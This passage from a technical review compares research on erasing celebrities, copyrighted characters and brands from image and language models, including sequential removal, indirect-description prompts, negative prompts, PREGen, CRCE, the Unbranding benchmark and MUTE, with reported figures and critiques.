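The other constraint deals with overlapping directions. CEASE adds up all earlier edits and uses a singular value decomposition to find the output directions that they have changed most. If the earlier edits already have a strong effect on the new target, it removes those directions from the new edit:

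Dᵢ = (I − UUᵀ)D̃ᵢ

Here D̃ᵢ is the edit before this step and the columns of U are the directions to avoid. If the edits no longer overlap, aᵢ·aⱼ is zero for every pair of different edits. The remaining terms are Σ(bᵢ·u)²‖aᵢ‖², one for each edit, so their number grows with N instead of N². The leftover effect therefore still grows, but more slowly. In practice CEASE avoids only the dominant directions, so some overlap remains.

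### A hundred celebrities, one at a time

Wu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another, replacing each with "person". They generated pictures of the removed celebrities and of 100 retained ones, and asked a vision-language model to name the person in each picture. In the table, FID compares each model's pictures of 1,000 everyday scenes with the unedited model's, so the unedited model scores zero. The last column gives the erase-and-retain score.

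| Method | Targets recognised | Retained people recognised | FID on everyday scenes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 | 0.21 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 61.5 | 0.22 |
| Concept ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.7 | 0 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 47.5 | 0.01 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 | 0.70 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 | 0.78 |

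The score is 2/(1/0.997 + 1/0.544), or 0.704, for SPEED and 2/(1/0.965 + 1/0.659), or 0.783, for CEASE. The vision-language model could name only 70.6% of the retained celebrities before any edit, so a perfect removal that left them unchanged would score 0.83, which is close to CEASE's score. These scores can't be compared directly with those from the joint removals, which used a different way of recognising people.

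A low figure for targets can also be misleading, as with UCE and SPEED. UCE's edited model produced black or noisy pictures for every kind of prompt. SPEED's model kept most of the retained people, but a prompt for Tom Cruise, one of the targets, gave noise instead of a generic portrait. This would protect his likeness but annoy a user who typed his name for a legitimate reason. CEASE still produced a coherent picture of someone else.

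Concept ablation and Sculpting Memory kept pictures of everyday scenes about as close to the original model's as CEASE did, but the edited models lost the ability to depict almost every celebrity.

Protecting the replacement accounts for most of CEASE's advantage. Adding only that constraint to SPEED raised recognition of retained people from 54.4% to 65.2%. Adding only the constraint on overlapping directions raised it to 63.7%. Using both gave 65.9%, so the overlap constraint adds little once the replacement is protected. The result also does not seem to depend on a favorable order of requests. In five random orders, the FID on everyday scenes averaged 46.3 and varied by less than one point, although the researchers did not report recognition rates for these runs.

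The theory explains less about why other methods fail. Wu and colleagues measured the leftover effect on the values directly. UCE's effect on everyday prompts and on one target ended up slightly smaller than CEASE's, although UCE's pictures were far worse. They did not measure changes to the keys, which UCE also edits and which may explain some of the difference.

CEASE also did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a larger text encoder. It left 34.2% of the targets recognisable, compared with 12.2% for SPEED, and kept 69.6% of the people it was meant to retain, compared with 72.0%. CEASE scored 0.68 and SPEED 0.79, the reverse of their ranking on version 1.4. The researchers say that CEASE still preserves more on version 2.1, which is true by their measures of image change but not by recognition. Embeddings in the larger encoder have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, so edits may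 overlap less and the extra constraints may do more harm than good.

### Starting again from the original weights

A company that has kept its original model may not need sequential edits, because it can recompute the edit for the whole list after each request. In *SPEED*'s own test, a joint edit for 100 celebrities took five seconds and kept 95% of the original accuracy on retained people. In Wu and colleagues' test, the sequential version kept 77%, and CEASE, which takes about 13 seconds for a single request, kept 93%. The tests used different recognisers and settings, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but recomputing looks at least as good as editing sequentially and takes little time. The comparison of sequential methods doesn't include this option.

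Sequential removal matters more for slower methods and for anyone who has only an already edited model. Seo and colleagues' method needed more than eight hours of preparation and training for 2,072 targets, which is a long time to repeat for each new legal request. A company could instead collect requests and retrain once a month, if the legal deadline is long enough.

### Targets that come back

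A developer will probably notice if a model outputs noise. A company that has promised to block a person has a more serious problem if the model starts producing that person again without anyone noticing.

*HyperErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures with the same 14 targets (nudity, three painters' styles and ten kinds of object). Applying ESD to the targets one after another raised the FID from about 18 to between 118 and 199, depending on the target and the order. The nudity detector then found at most one bare body part, compared with 621 before the edits, but only because the model could hardly draw anything. Using ESD to remove all 14 at once gave an FID of 22.6.

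Their own method trains a separate network that produces a small weight change for each prompt. When this network learned the targets one after another, the pictures stayed clean, but the earliest removal wore off because later training overwrote what the network had learned. When nudity came first, the detector found 666 body parts, more than in the unedited model, compared with 359 when the network learned all 14 targets together. An object removed first still appeared in 69.2% of pictures, compared with 3.9% after joint training.

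Sun and colleagues take the clean pictures as a sign that the method suits sequential use. For a legal restriction, the return of the first target matters more. However, they used the simplest possible procedure, with no safeguard to keep earlier targets removed, so a modified version might do better.

George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, tested a sequence of removals closer to the requests a company might receive. They removed Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Pikachu, Spiderman, Mickey Mouse and five other targets from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and averaged the results over five random orders. Their method, LACU, chooses a replacement for each prompt instead of one for each target. To remove "apple", it might change a prompt for a sliced apple on a wooden board into one for a sliced red fruit on the same board.

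LACU picks the replacement by giving the model the same noisy pictures with both prompts and measuring how much its predictions differ. A small difference means the model needs only a small change. LACU finds the target's ten closest neighbours the same way and trains the model on them during the removal so that it keeps them. After each removal, LACU repeats these comparisons with the updated model.

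The table gives the share of removed targets that a vision-language model no longer recognised after ten removals, and the share of retained concepts that it still recognised after one removal and after ten.

| Method | Targets removed after 10 | Similar concepts kept, 1 → 10 | Other concepts kept, 1 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 97% | 69% → 3% | 83% → 2% |
| UCE | 96% | 65% → 8% | 39% → 5% |
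| Gradient projection | 83% | 68% → 61% | 85% → 71% |
| DUGE | 74% | 70% → 62% | 85% → 73% |
| LACU | 90% | 84% → 72% | 89% → 87% |

MACE handled 100 celebrities well in a joint removal but was useless after ten sequential ones. DUGE, which was designed for sequential removal, preserved much more but left about a quarter of the pictures of removed targets recognisable. It had removed 96% after the first request, so either the later removals were weaker or the earlier targets had begun to return, but the averages don't show which. LACU gives the best balance, but one in ten pictures still shows the target, and each removal takes about an hour on three high-end GPUs.

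Choosing a new replacement each time also solves a problem specific to removal requests from people. If a developer replaces one actor with another, the second actor may later ask for removal too. With a fixed replacement, the later edit can map that actor to themselves, which does nothing. George and colleagues report that LACU picks another replacement and removes the new target as effectively as before.

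Good results after ten removals do not guarantee good results after 100. Gradient projection still kept 61% of similar concepts after the ten removals in this test, but after 100 removals in Wu and colleagues' experiment it kept none of the celebrities it was meant to retain. Sculpting Memory kept 58% in the first test and 0.3% in the second. The models, targets and settings were not identical, so the number of removals may not explain all of the difference.

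### Long sequences, newer models and reversals

The longest of these sequences had 100 removals, far fewer than a large service might receive. Wu and colleagues say that longer tests would be demanding because each step would require generating and checking thousands of pictures. CEASE may also be limited in how many removals it can handle, because a layer's output has a fixed number of dimensions and a very long sequence will leave few directions unused.

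There is even less evidence from newer models. Wu and colleagues tested only versions of Stable Diffusion and suggest testing FLUX, a newer image model, next. Sun and colleagues applied their method to FLUX, but only to remove nudity, not a sequence of targets. Lee, Mai and colleagues leave open whether the same problems arise in video and speech models, and whether attackers can recover a target more easily as more removals follow. The second question matters for a company that publishes its model's weights.

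None of these studies tests whether a removal can be reversed. A company would need to reverse one if an actor who had asked to be blocked later sold the company a licence, or if a court lifted an injunction. With a linear edit, the developer could store each Dᵢ and subtract it later. That would undo the change meant for the actor, but the small effects of all the other edits would remain, so the likeness might come back slightly wrong. Recomputing the edit from the original weights without the actor's name would avoid this.

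Removals are easier to reverse when each person has a separate gate, because the developer can delete one gate and leave the others in place. Seo and colleagues use a single module for all targets, so the developer would probably have to retrain it to let the model produce one actor again.

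## Experiments with descriptions in place of names

Several image models generate Mario, the Nintendo character, from the prompt "videogame, plumber", even though it doesn't name him. Most of the removal experiments so far used prompts that contain the target's name, so they don't show what happens with indirect descriptions like this.

### Why generic words produce a particular character

An image model trains on captioned pictures and learns to draw whatever usually appears with a given set of words. A picture on the web whose caption contains both "videogame" and "plumber" probably shows Mario, so a model prompted with those two words will most likely draw him, even if the user wanted a new character.

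*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure this systematically. Its benchmark, CopyCat, has 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. The researchers tested five image models (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and OpenAI's DALL·E 3) and one video model, VideoFusion. Most of the detailed results come from Playground v2.5, which they chose for its image quality.

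The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to judge the results. They asked it whether a picture contained any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. To check its answers, six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures themselves, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict on 82.5%. Agreement fell to 69% when the question named the character to look for. Because GPT-4V was wrong about roughly one picture in six, its verdicts can show that a defence works but can't reliably distinguish two defences whose results differ by one or two characters.

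When prompted by name, Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters (60%). When prompted with GPT-4's descriptions of the characters' appearance, which were about 60 words long and left out the names, it produced about 48%. That figure seems to be for well-chosen descriptions. GPT-4 wrote 100 for each character, and the researchers ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the name's. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters, and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16. In another test, descriptions produced 21.

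Short lists of keywords worked almost as well. GPT-4 proposed 50 keywords for each character, and the researchers compared several ways of picking the best. The most effective was to count how often a keyword appeared with the character's name in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images. Five keywords chosen this way produced about 20 characters. Twenty keywords produced 28, and 50 produced 30, as many as the names did.

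Counting the same words in text-only collections usually gave weaker keywords. He and colleagues suggest this is because image models more often train on captioned images. A caption that mentions Mario and plumbing connects both words to a picture of Mario, while a web article connects them only to each other. The model can learn to connect "plumbing" with the picture, and that connection can still apply when a later prompt leaves out the name.

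Misspelling a character's name was much less effective at producing the character than describing it. When the researchers replaced one random letter in each name, Playground produced only eight of the 50 characters, and when they replaced three letters it produced one. A blocklist for a model like this needs to catch descriptions more than misspellings. DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named a character but still drew recognisable characters from some of the 60-word descriptions. The researchers show examples but give no rate.

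### Rewriting prompts and steering away from a name

He and colleagues tested two defences that leave the model's weights alone. The first is prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. They simulated this with GPT-4 and an adapted version of DALL·E's instructions, which tell the language model to describe a clearly different character. Rewriting reduced the number of detected characters from 30 to 14.

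One of the paper's examples shows why rewriting prompts did not work better. GPT-4 turned the prompt "Mario" into a request for a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. The rewritten prompt omits the name but still describes Mario well. On average, rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained 0.67 of the character's top five caption keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that did not.

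The second defence is a negative prompt, a separate text that lists what the picture should not contain. At each step, a diffusion model normally predicts the noise once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one:

ε = ε(negative) + w[ε(prompt) − ε(negative)]

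Here ε is the predicted noise and w is the strength. Most of these tests use w = 3, which gives 3ε(prompt) − 2ε(negative), so each step moves the picture away from what the negative prompt would have produced.

The table shows how many of the 50 characters GPT-4V detected in Playground's pictures when the user's prompt was the character's name.

| Negative prompt | User's prompt unchanged | User's prompt rewritten |
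|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Name and five caption keywords | 20.7 | 5.0 |
| Name and ten keywords of two kinds | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The general phrase "copyrighted character" did not help, probably because few captions describe a picture that way. The name and the keywords helped, and with rewriting they reduced the number of characters from 30 to about 5. The strongest combination left between 2 and 5 characters on each of the four open image models. It was less effective on video, where the number fell from 28 to 11.

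To test whether the defence made the pictures less useful to users, the researchers had another model estimate the probability that each picture showed the right general kind of thing, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The average rose from 0.75 with no defence to 0.81 with the strongest combination, perhaps because rewritten prompts are more detailed. But this measure counts any cartoon mouse as a success, even if the user wanted Mickey for a lawful parody. It also would not detect a change in the clothes or colours the user had asked for.

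The fall from 30 to 5 applies only to prompts that gave the name. For 60-word descriptions, He and colleagues tested a negative prompt containing the name, without rewriting the description. The count fell from 21 to about 10, and the consistency score stayed at 0.78.

To use this defence, the service has to work out which character the user is describing. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that it could. In a separate test, they asked a language model whether a prompt resembled any copyrighted character. It correctly flagged 93.7% of 200 descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary prompts. A search through a database of character descriptions did slightly worse on both counts.

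If one prompt in 100 described a protected character, this false alarm rate would make nearly four in five alarms false. Out of 10,000 prompts, the language model would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 329. That would be a serious problem if the service refused every flagged request, but if it only added a name to the negative prompt, most of the wrongly flagged users would probably not notice.

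### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, start from the way copyright treats originality. The law protects distinctive expression strongly and common expression weakly. Mickey Mouse has strong protection because he looks so different from an ordinary drawing of a mouse. They define the originality of a picture c, given a prompt x, as its average distance from the pictures y that people would typically make for that prompt:

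originality(c | x) = average of d(c, y)

A generative model supplies the typical pictures. The researchers' method, genericization, generates several pictures for a request and returns the one with the lowest average distance from the others. The distance d between two pictures is one minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors.

Suppose the prompt is "a mustachioed character" and the model draws three ordinary men and one Mario. The ordinary men are 0.2 apart, and Mario is 0.6 from each of them. Each ordinary man's average distance from the other three images is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3, or 0.33, while Mario's is 0.6, so the user gets an ordinary man.

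The same calculation fails if most of the pictures show Mario. With three Marios and one ordinary man, for example, the Marios have the lower average, so the method returns one of them. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that the phrase "Italian plumber" is strongly associated with Mario.

Their full method, PREGen, reduces this risk by rewriting the user's prompt and then writing 20 variations on the result. It generates one picture from each variation, with a negative prompt, and returns the most typical of the 20. Using different wordings makes it less likely that one phrase will make most of the pictures resemble the same character.

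When prompted with the CopyCat characters' names, Playground produced 39.3 detected characters with no defence, 6.7 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and 3.3 with PREGen. With descriptions of about 50 words, the numbers were 13.3, 1.3 and zero. PREGen also reached zero for descriptions on Stable Diffusion XL, but on PixArt-α one character was detected with either PREGen or the simpler defence.

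The two studies report quite different baselines for the same model and characters. Chiba-Okabe and Su counted more characters generated from names than He and colleagues did (39 against 30) and fewer from descriptions (13 against 21). They used new descriptions and possibly a different judge, so the two studies' results can't be compared directly. PREGen's advantage for names is fairly convincing because it at least halved the count on all three models. For descriptions, the drop from 1.3 characters to zero is too small to prove an advantage.

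PREGen's main drawback is the computing it needs, since it generates 20 pictures and throws away 19. With ten pictures, it did at least as well as the simpler defence. Its pictures matched the details of the user's prompt less closely, although they still showed the right general kind of character. Chiba-Okabe and Su warn that choosing the most typical picture could reinforce stereotypes. If most of the plumbers a model draws are white men, for example, PREGen will tend to return a white man. Like He and colleagues, Chiba-Okabe and Su assumed that the service knew which name to put in the negative prompt.

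### Whether erasure also blocks descriptions

Rewriting, negative prompts and PREGen, like other filters, don't protect a model whose weights are public. Erasure might, but researchers often test it only with names. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed 100 celebrities and left 3.4% recognisable. This is a strong result, but they measured it with prompts that named each person. Their test of "implicit" prompts covers sexual and violent content.

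Erasure will probably miss some descriptions, because most edits target the embedding of a name, and a phrase with the same meaning can have a distant embedding. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) found that "dog" was 0.42 from "cat" but 0.54 from "guide dog" in CLIP's embedding space. An edit that spreads outward from "dog" could therefore damage the model's depictions of cats before it removed guide dogs.

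Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods with names, synonyms, and short and long descriptions written by ChatGPT. One description of "dog" is a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a walk. The researchers removed 79 kinds of everyday object, one at a time. After erasure with MACE, one of the five methods, the object was still recognisable in 1.4% of pictures when they used its name, 9.5% when they used synonyms and 29.5% when they used long descriptions. The unedited model drew the object from a long description in 76.8% of pictures, so MACE had removed much of the ability but far from all of it.

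The same methods appear to do much better with celebrities. Long descriptions produced the right person in 2.4% of pictures after MACE and 0.3% after UCE. However, they did so in only 7.5% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, so there was little to remove. Mario's cap and overalls are easy to describe, but a description of an actor's face usually fits many other people. A newer model that follows long prompts more closely might draw the right person more often, which would make the test harder.

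*Erasing with Precision* avoids this problem by using only indirect prompts that make the original model draw the target. This tests the edit more strictly but exaggerates how often an ordinary description would succeed. In one example, after the researchers removed Van Gogh's style with a method called SPM, the model still produced a picture in his style when asked for "a painting of starry night".

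Prompts that give a person's role or nickname evoke that person more easily than prompts that describe their appearance. Xue and colleagues tested 15 celebrities and 15 fictional characters with phrases such as "Kelly Kapoor" for Mindy Kaling, who played that character on television, and "Disney's iconic mascot" for Mickey Mouse. A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the target. Before any edit, such phrases produced the right celebrity in 17.9% of pictures and the right character in 30.1%.

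The table shows how often a judge recognised the target before and after each restriction. The first two rows give this as a share of characters, and the other rows as a share of pictures.

| Restriction | Targets | With the name | With an indirect description | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and negative prompt | Characters | 78.6% → 13.4% | 26.6% → 2.6% | Chiba-Okabe and Su |
| PREGen | Characters | 78.6% → 6.6% | 26.6% → 0% | Chiba-Okabe and Su |
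| ESD | Characters | 88.3% → 3.3% | 30.1% → 7.7% | Xue and colleagues |
| CRCE | Characters | 88.3% → 0% | 30.1% → 7.5% | Xue and colleagues |
| ESD | Celebrities | 90.9% → 1.8% | 17.9% → 10.8% | Xue and colleagues |
| CRCE | Celebrities | 90.9% → 1.8% | 17.9% → 1.3% | Xue and colleagues |
| MACE | Objects | 94.3% → 1.4% | 76.8% → 29.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| UCE | Objects | 94.3% → 17.4% | 76.8% → 26.2% | Wei and colleagues |

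ESD removed 98% of the celebrity pictures that a name had produced, but only 40% of those that a role or nickname had produced. The defences outside the weights removed at least 90% of the characters that descriptions had produced. On these figures, erasing a name protects less well against descriptions than a good filter does. The comparison is rough, because the models, prompts and judges differ, and the filters were given the identity of the character each prompt described.

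### Erasing the descriptions too

CRCE, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, extends ESD to phrases that refer to the same target. A language model writes a list of such phrases, along with a list of similar concepts to retain, and rates its confidence in each entry between 0.2 and 1. The training then minimises:

ESD's error on the name + average of C‖ε(p) − ε*‖² + average of C‖ε(r) − ε₀(r)‖²

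C is the confidence rating, p is a phrase for the target, and ε* is the prediction that ESD trains the model to make for the name. The last term keeps the prediction for each retained concept r close to the original model's prediction, ε₀(r). Each training step uses five phrases and three retained concepts, drawn at random from the lists.

For celebrities, CRCE worked almost as well against indirect phrases as against names, and the model still drew 87.0% of the people it was meant to retain, compared with 68.4% after ESD. For characters, CRCE did no better than ESD against indirect phrases, though it retained more of the other characters. The test phrases did not appear in training, but they came from the same language model and the same lists as the training phrases. A user's own description of Mickey Mouse could be much less similar to the training phrases.

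The written phrases seem to matter. Xue and colleagues also trained a version that used random points near the name's embedding in place of the phrases, and it left 20.0% of characters recognisable even when the prompt gave the name. This supports their view that closeness in the embedding space is a poor guide to meaning.

Other researchers add pictures to the training. *Beyond Text Prompts* blends the embeddings of many related phrases and combines them with reference images of the target. It warns that reference images can make a model lose unrelated things with a similar shape, pose or setting. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove Taylor Swift using 50 pairs of pictures, each made up of a picture of her and a copy with an invented face. They added noise to the original and trained the model to denoise it towards the copy, both with the prompt and with an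 empty one.

After this training, a celebrity detector did not find Swift in any of the pictures prompted with her name, and the quality of everyday scenes hardly changed. An edit that depends less on her name might also work better against descriptions, but the researchers tested only one celebrity and did not try ordinary descriptions of her. People have recovered erased identities and styles from edited models without using a name, with optimised inputs or further training.

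### When the user only wants a plumber

"The 45th President of the United States" fits one person, so someone who types it is asking for Donald Trump as clearly as if they had typed his name. Blocking that phrase restricts users little more than blocking the name does. "Videogame plumber" could describe many characters, and it leads to Mario only because of the pictures the model trained on. A game designer who types it may want a new character. If the service refuses, the designer misses out on a lawful drawing. If it returns Mario, the designer may use a protected character without realising it, and He et al. point out that users can be liable for infringement in such cases too.

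The most useful response to this request is a plumber who doesn't look like Mario. Adding "Mario" to the negative prompt is an easy way to try to get this result. Adding keywords such as "red hat" is riskier, because a user may have asked for a red hat on a character who otherwise looks nothing like Mario.

Longer descriptions are harder to classify. Anyone may draw a moustache, a cap or a pair of overalls, and copyright generally does not protect elements that are typical of a genre, but the combination can still be Mario. A designer could describe this combination by accident, and someone trying to get past a filter could type the same words, so a prompt filter can't reliably tell the two apart. The court in the Guangzhou Ultraman case avoided this difficulty by looking at the pictures the service produced in normal use.

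The low false alarm rate in He and colleagues' detector test is weak evidence about such cases, because they considered the test's ordinary prompts unlikely to raise copyright issues. A detector would probably make more mistakes on requests for plumbers, cartoon mice and caped heroes, where mistakes matter most.

Erasing a concept also interferes with similar concepts. In Wei and colleagues' tests, removing an object with MACE reduced the share of pictures in which the model drew similar objects from 94.5% to 79.4%.

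Some methods resist descriptions only because they remove nearly everything similar. In Xue and colleagues' tests, Receler lowered the recognition rate for characters prompted by indirect phrases to 1.7%, much lower than ESD or CRCE did. But the edited model drew only 0.9% of the characters it was supposed to keep, down from 86.8% before the edit. UCE kept only 1.0% in those tests. Its settings may have been too strong, because in Wei and colleagues' tests it still drew 81.4% of the celebrities most similar to the target. A fair test of whether a model can no longer draw Mario should therefore include requests for an ordinary plumber and other game characters, as well as descriptions of Mario.

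## Experiments on brands and product designs

Image models add logos to ordinary products, much as they draw Mario when asked for a videogame plumber. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine image models for 30 everyday objects, such as laptops and chips, and checked 79,200 pictures by hand. Electronic devices and luxury cars were the most likely to have an unrequested logo. For nearly every object that appeared with logos, a single brand accounted for more than 73% of the branded pictures. Adding "without brand" to the prompt made little difference and sometimes produced more logos.

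A model restricted from drawing Bill Clinton can comply by drawing a stranger, but a model that removes a brand usually has to keep the product, because someone who asks for a BMW on a mountain road still wants a car and BMW has no claim over cars in general. The logo is the easier part to remove, because it is small and the car is complete without it. But a product's shape can also identify its maker, as BMW's double "kidney" grille and Coca-Cola's contoured bottle do. To remove this trade dress, the model has to redraw part of the product.

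### The Unbranding benchmark

Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to Unbranding*, built the first benchmark for this task. It has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands, including three car makers, three sportswear companies, two airlines, Coca-Cola, Apple and McDonald's. For each brand, about 50 prompts include its name and up to 100 more describe it indirectly, such as "German car" for BMW. The researchers kept a prompt only if a captioning model named the brand when describing the resulting picture. The benchmark therefore exaggerates how often an ordinary request for a German car produces a BMW.

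Newer models reproduce brands more often. The target brand was recognisable in 49% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 62% from Stable Diffusion XL and 75% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. For Nike, the figure rose from 65% on the oldest model to 100% on the newest.

The judge, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, assigns each picture to one of the 12 brands or to "no brand", with instructions to consider the product's design as well as its logo. The brand residual is the share of pictures that it still assigns to the target brand after a removal. In a trial on 2,400 pictures, half of them unbranded, the judge was right 90.8% of the time but assigned a brand to 21.3% of the unbranded pictures. These figures are inconsistent with an even split, because the false alarms alone would bring accuracy below 90%. Some of the brand residual may still come from generic cars that the judge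 mistakes for BMWs.

The other score, semantic fidelity, measures how much of the original picture the edit preserves. CLIP compares the pictures before and after the edit, and a pair that differs too much scores zero. The vision-language model rates the remaining pairs from 0 to 10, ignoring missing logos. It gives 7 or more if the object is clearly the same, and 4 to 6 if the new picture shows a different object of the same kind. A model that replaces a BMW with a good generic car gets only 4 to 6, though many users would be satisfied with the result.

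Malarz and colleagues digitally painted out the round badges in 99 generated pictures of BMWs to separate the effect of the logo from that of the trade dress. The judge still identified every car as a BMW, as it had before the change. A filter that only checks for logos would have passed all 99. The test doesn't show which features the judge relied on. The judge also had only three car makers to choose from, and its tendency to identify brands in unbranded pictures may have contributed to the result.

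### Losing the brand or losing the car

The researchers applied existing erasure methods to one brand at a time. The table shows some of the results. The rows for unedited models are calculated from the benchmark's formula, using a fidelity of 100% because each picture is compared with itself.

| Model | Method | Brand residual | Semantic fidelity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unedited | 46.8% | 100% | 76.6% |
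| | SDD | 1.1% | 2.6% | 50.8% |
| | RECE | 7.9% | 23.7% | 57.9% |
| | MACE | 20.8% | 10.7% | 45.0% |
| | ESD-x | 23.7% | 43.5% | 59.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Unedited | 58.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| | ESD-u | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| | UCE | 32.0% | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Unedited | 74.7% | 100% | 62.7% |
| | ESD-x | 18.2% | 13.7% | 47.8% |
| | EraseAnything | 57.7% | 71.2% | 56.7% |

SDD trains the model to respond to the brand's name as it would to an empty prompt. It cut the brand residual to 1.08%, but semantic fidelity fell to 2.63%, so almost nothing of the original pictures was left. Even with "car" as the replacement concept for BMW, MACE kept only 10.7% fidelity. By contrast, a negative prompt hardly changed how often the brand appeared in pictures from any of the three models.

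The combined score is the ordinary average of semantic fidelity and the share of pictures without the brand. As a result, ESD-u scores 50% on Stable Diffusion XL although its fidelity is zero, and every method in the study scores worse than the unedited model. The harmonic mean, which Lu and colleagues used for celebrities, would handle the extremes more sensibly. On that measure, SDD would score 0.05, and UCE on Stable Diffusion XL would score 0.67, ahead of the unedited model's 0.59. But on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unedited model would still come first, with 0.69.

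UCE might have done better if the researchers had given it a list of concepts to retain. They also edited a separate copy of the model for each brand, so the results don't show what happens when a company removes all 12 brands from one model.

### Better results on narrower tests

Some later studies report much cleaner removals but test for less. In *Obliviate*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) applied their training to three models that build a picture from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds a sentence. The training reduced the share of pictures with a visible Coca-Cola logo from 88–99% to 0.2–5.2%, with little loss of general picture quality. However, they asked the judges only whether the logo was visible, so a contoured bottle with a blank red label would count as a success.

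They also compared two ways of specifying what the training should remove. With the phrase "Coca-Cola logo", the logo remained in 5.2% of one model's pictures. With a description of white handwritten lettering on a red background, it remained in 54.5%, even though the description included the brand's name. The other two models showed the same pattern. *DOGS* (2026), a study of logo generation, also found that ordinary generators reproduced existing trademarks most often when the prompt named the brand. Whether a model reproduces a logo seems to depend heavily on the brand's name, while the BMW test suggests that trade dress is part of how the model represents the product itself.

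Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, guide the parts of a picture where a brand is emerging toward an unbranded alternative, without changing the model's weights. They tested four brands from the Unbranding benchmark, using only prompts that name the brands. Their method succeeded in 98.3% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for UCE and 10.8% with no restriction. However, they count partial removal as success, and in a speed test on other prompts, their method increased the time per picture from 2.6 to 14.0 seconds.

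The brand also affects how much of the rest of the picture survives. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) trains ESD on 20 varied scenes instead of the bare name. For Apple, this cut the brand residual from 16.3% to 8.5% and raised fidelity from 70.1% to 78.9%. For McDonald's, both versions removed the brand completely, but fidelity was only 17.7% when trained on the name and 31.9% when trained on scenes. A McDonald's meal or restaurant may have little left without its branding, while a laptop looks much the same without the Apple logo.

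### Brands in text

A language model's answer can also identify a brand after a filter has deleted the brand's name. For example, a description of a soft drink in a contoured bottle, with white script on a red label, still identifies Coca-Cola. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues "textual trade dress" and counts slogans, product names and founders among them.

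The main test has 5,378 prompts about 20 brands in cars, drinks, food, sportswear and technology. Some prompts ask for a recommendation or a short scene, while others quote a slogan or describe a product. A language model checks each answer for the brand's name and, separately, for any cue on a list for that brand. Before any restriction, the four models named the target brand in 47% to 60% of answers and used one of its cues in 37% to 42%. When the prompt contained a slogan or a product description, cues appeared more often than names, so a name filter would have missed many of these answers.

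The researchers tried four unlearning methods that retrain the weights, and two restrictions that use only a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. One was a fixed instruction not to mention the brand. The other was their own method, MUTE, which searches for a better instruction:

1. A language model writes up to 24 candidate instructions for one brand.
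2. The target model answers about 100 questions related to the brand and 300 unrelated ones under each instruction.
3. A judge calculates L, the share of brand-related answers that reveal the brand, and R, the share of unrelated answers that are correct. The instruction's score is the harmonic mean of 1 − L and R.
4. The language model writes variations on the five best instructions so far. After three rounds of variations, the method keeps the best instruction it has found.

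The table gives the share of answers that named the target, followed by the share that contained one of its cues. On three of the models, SimNPO had the lowest share of answers naming the target among the four unlearning methods.

| Model | Unrestricted | SimNPO | Fixed instruction | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% / 37.1% | 39.2% / 23.0% | 2.6% / 22.4% | 1.2% / 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.7% / 37.2% | 35.4% / 29.1% | 12.9% / 20.2% | 8.2% / 21.5% |
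| Qwen3-14B | 59.5% / 42.3% | 41.0% / 29.4% | 19.9% / 23.0% | 7.1% / 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% / 40.0% | 41.6% / 30.8% | 19.8% / 20.1% | 9.0% / 10.3% |

MUTE clearly suppresses names better than the fixed instruction does, though on Mistral it was slightly worse at suppressing cues. The comparison with unlearning is less fair, because the researchers rejected any training settings for the unlearning methods that brought answer quality below 4.5 out of 5, if a better one was available. This probably ruled out the stronger removals. They did not apply that limit to MUTE, whose answers on Mistral averaged 4.1. Mistral's accuracy on general factual questions also fell from 63.8% to 51.1% under MUTE, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the method does not sacrifice general usefulness.

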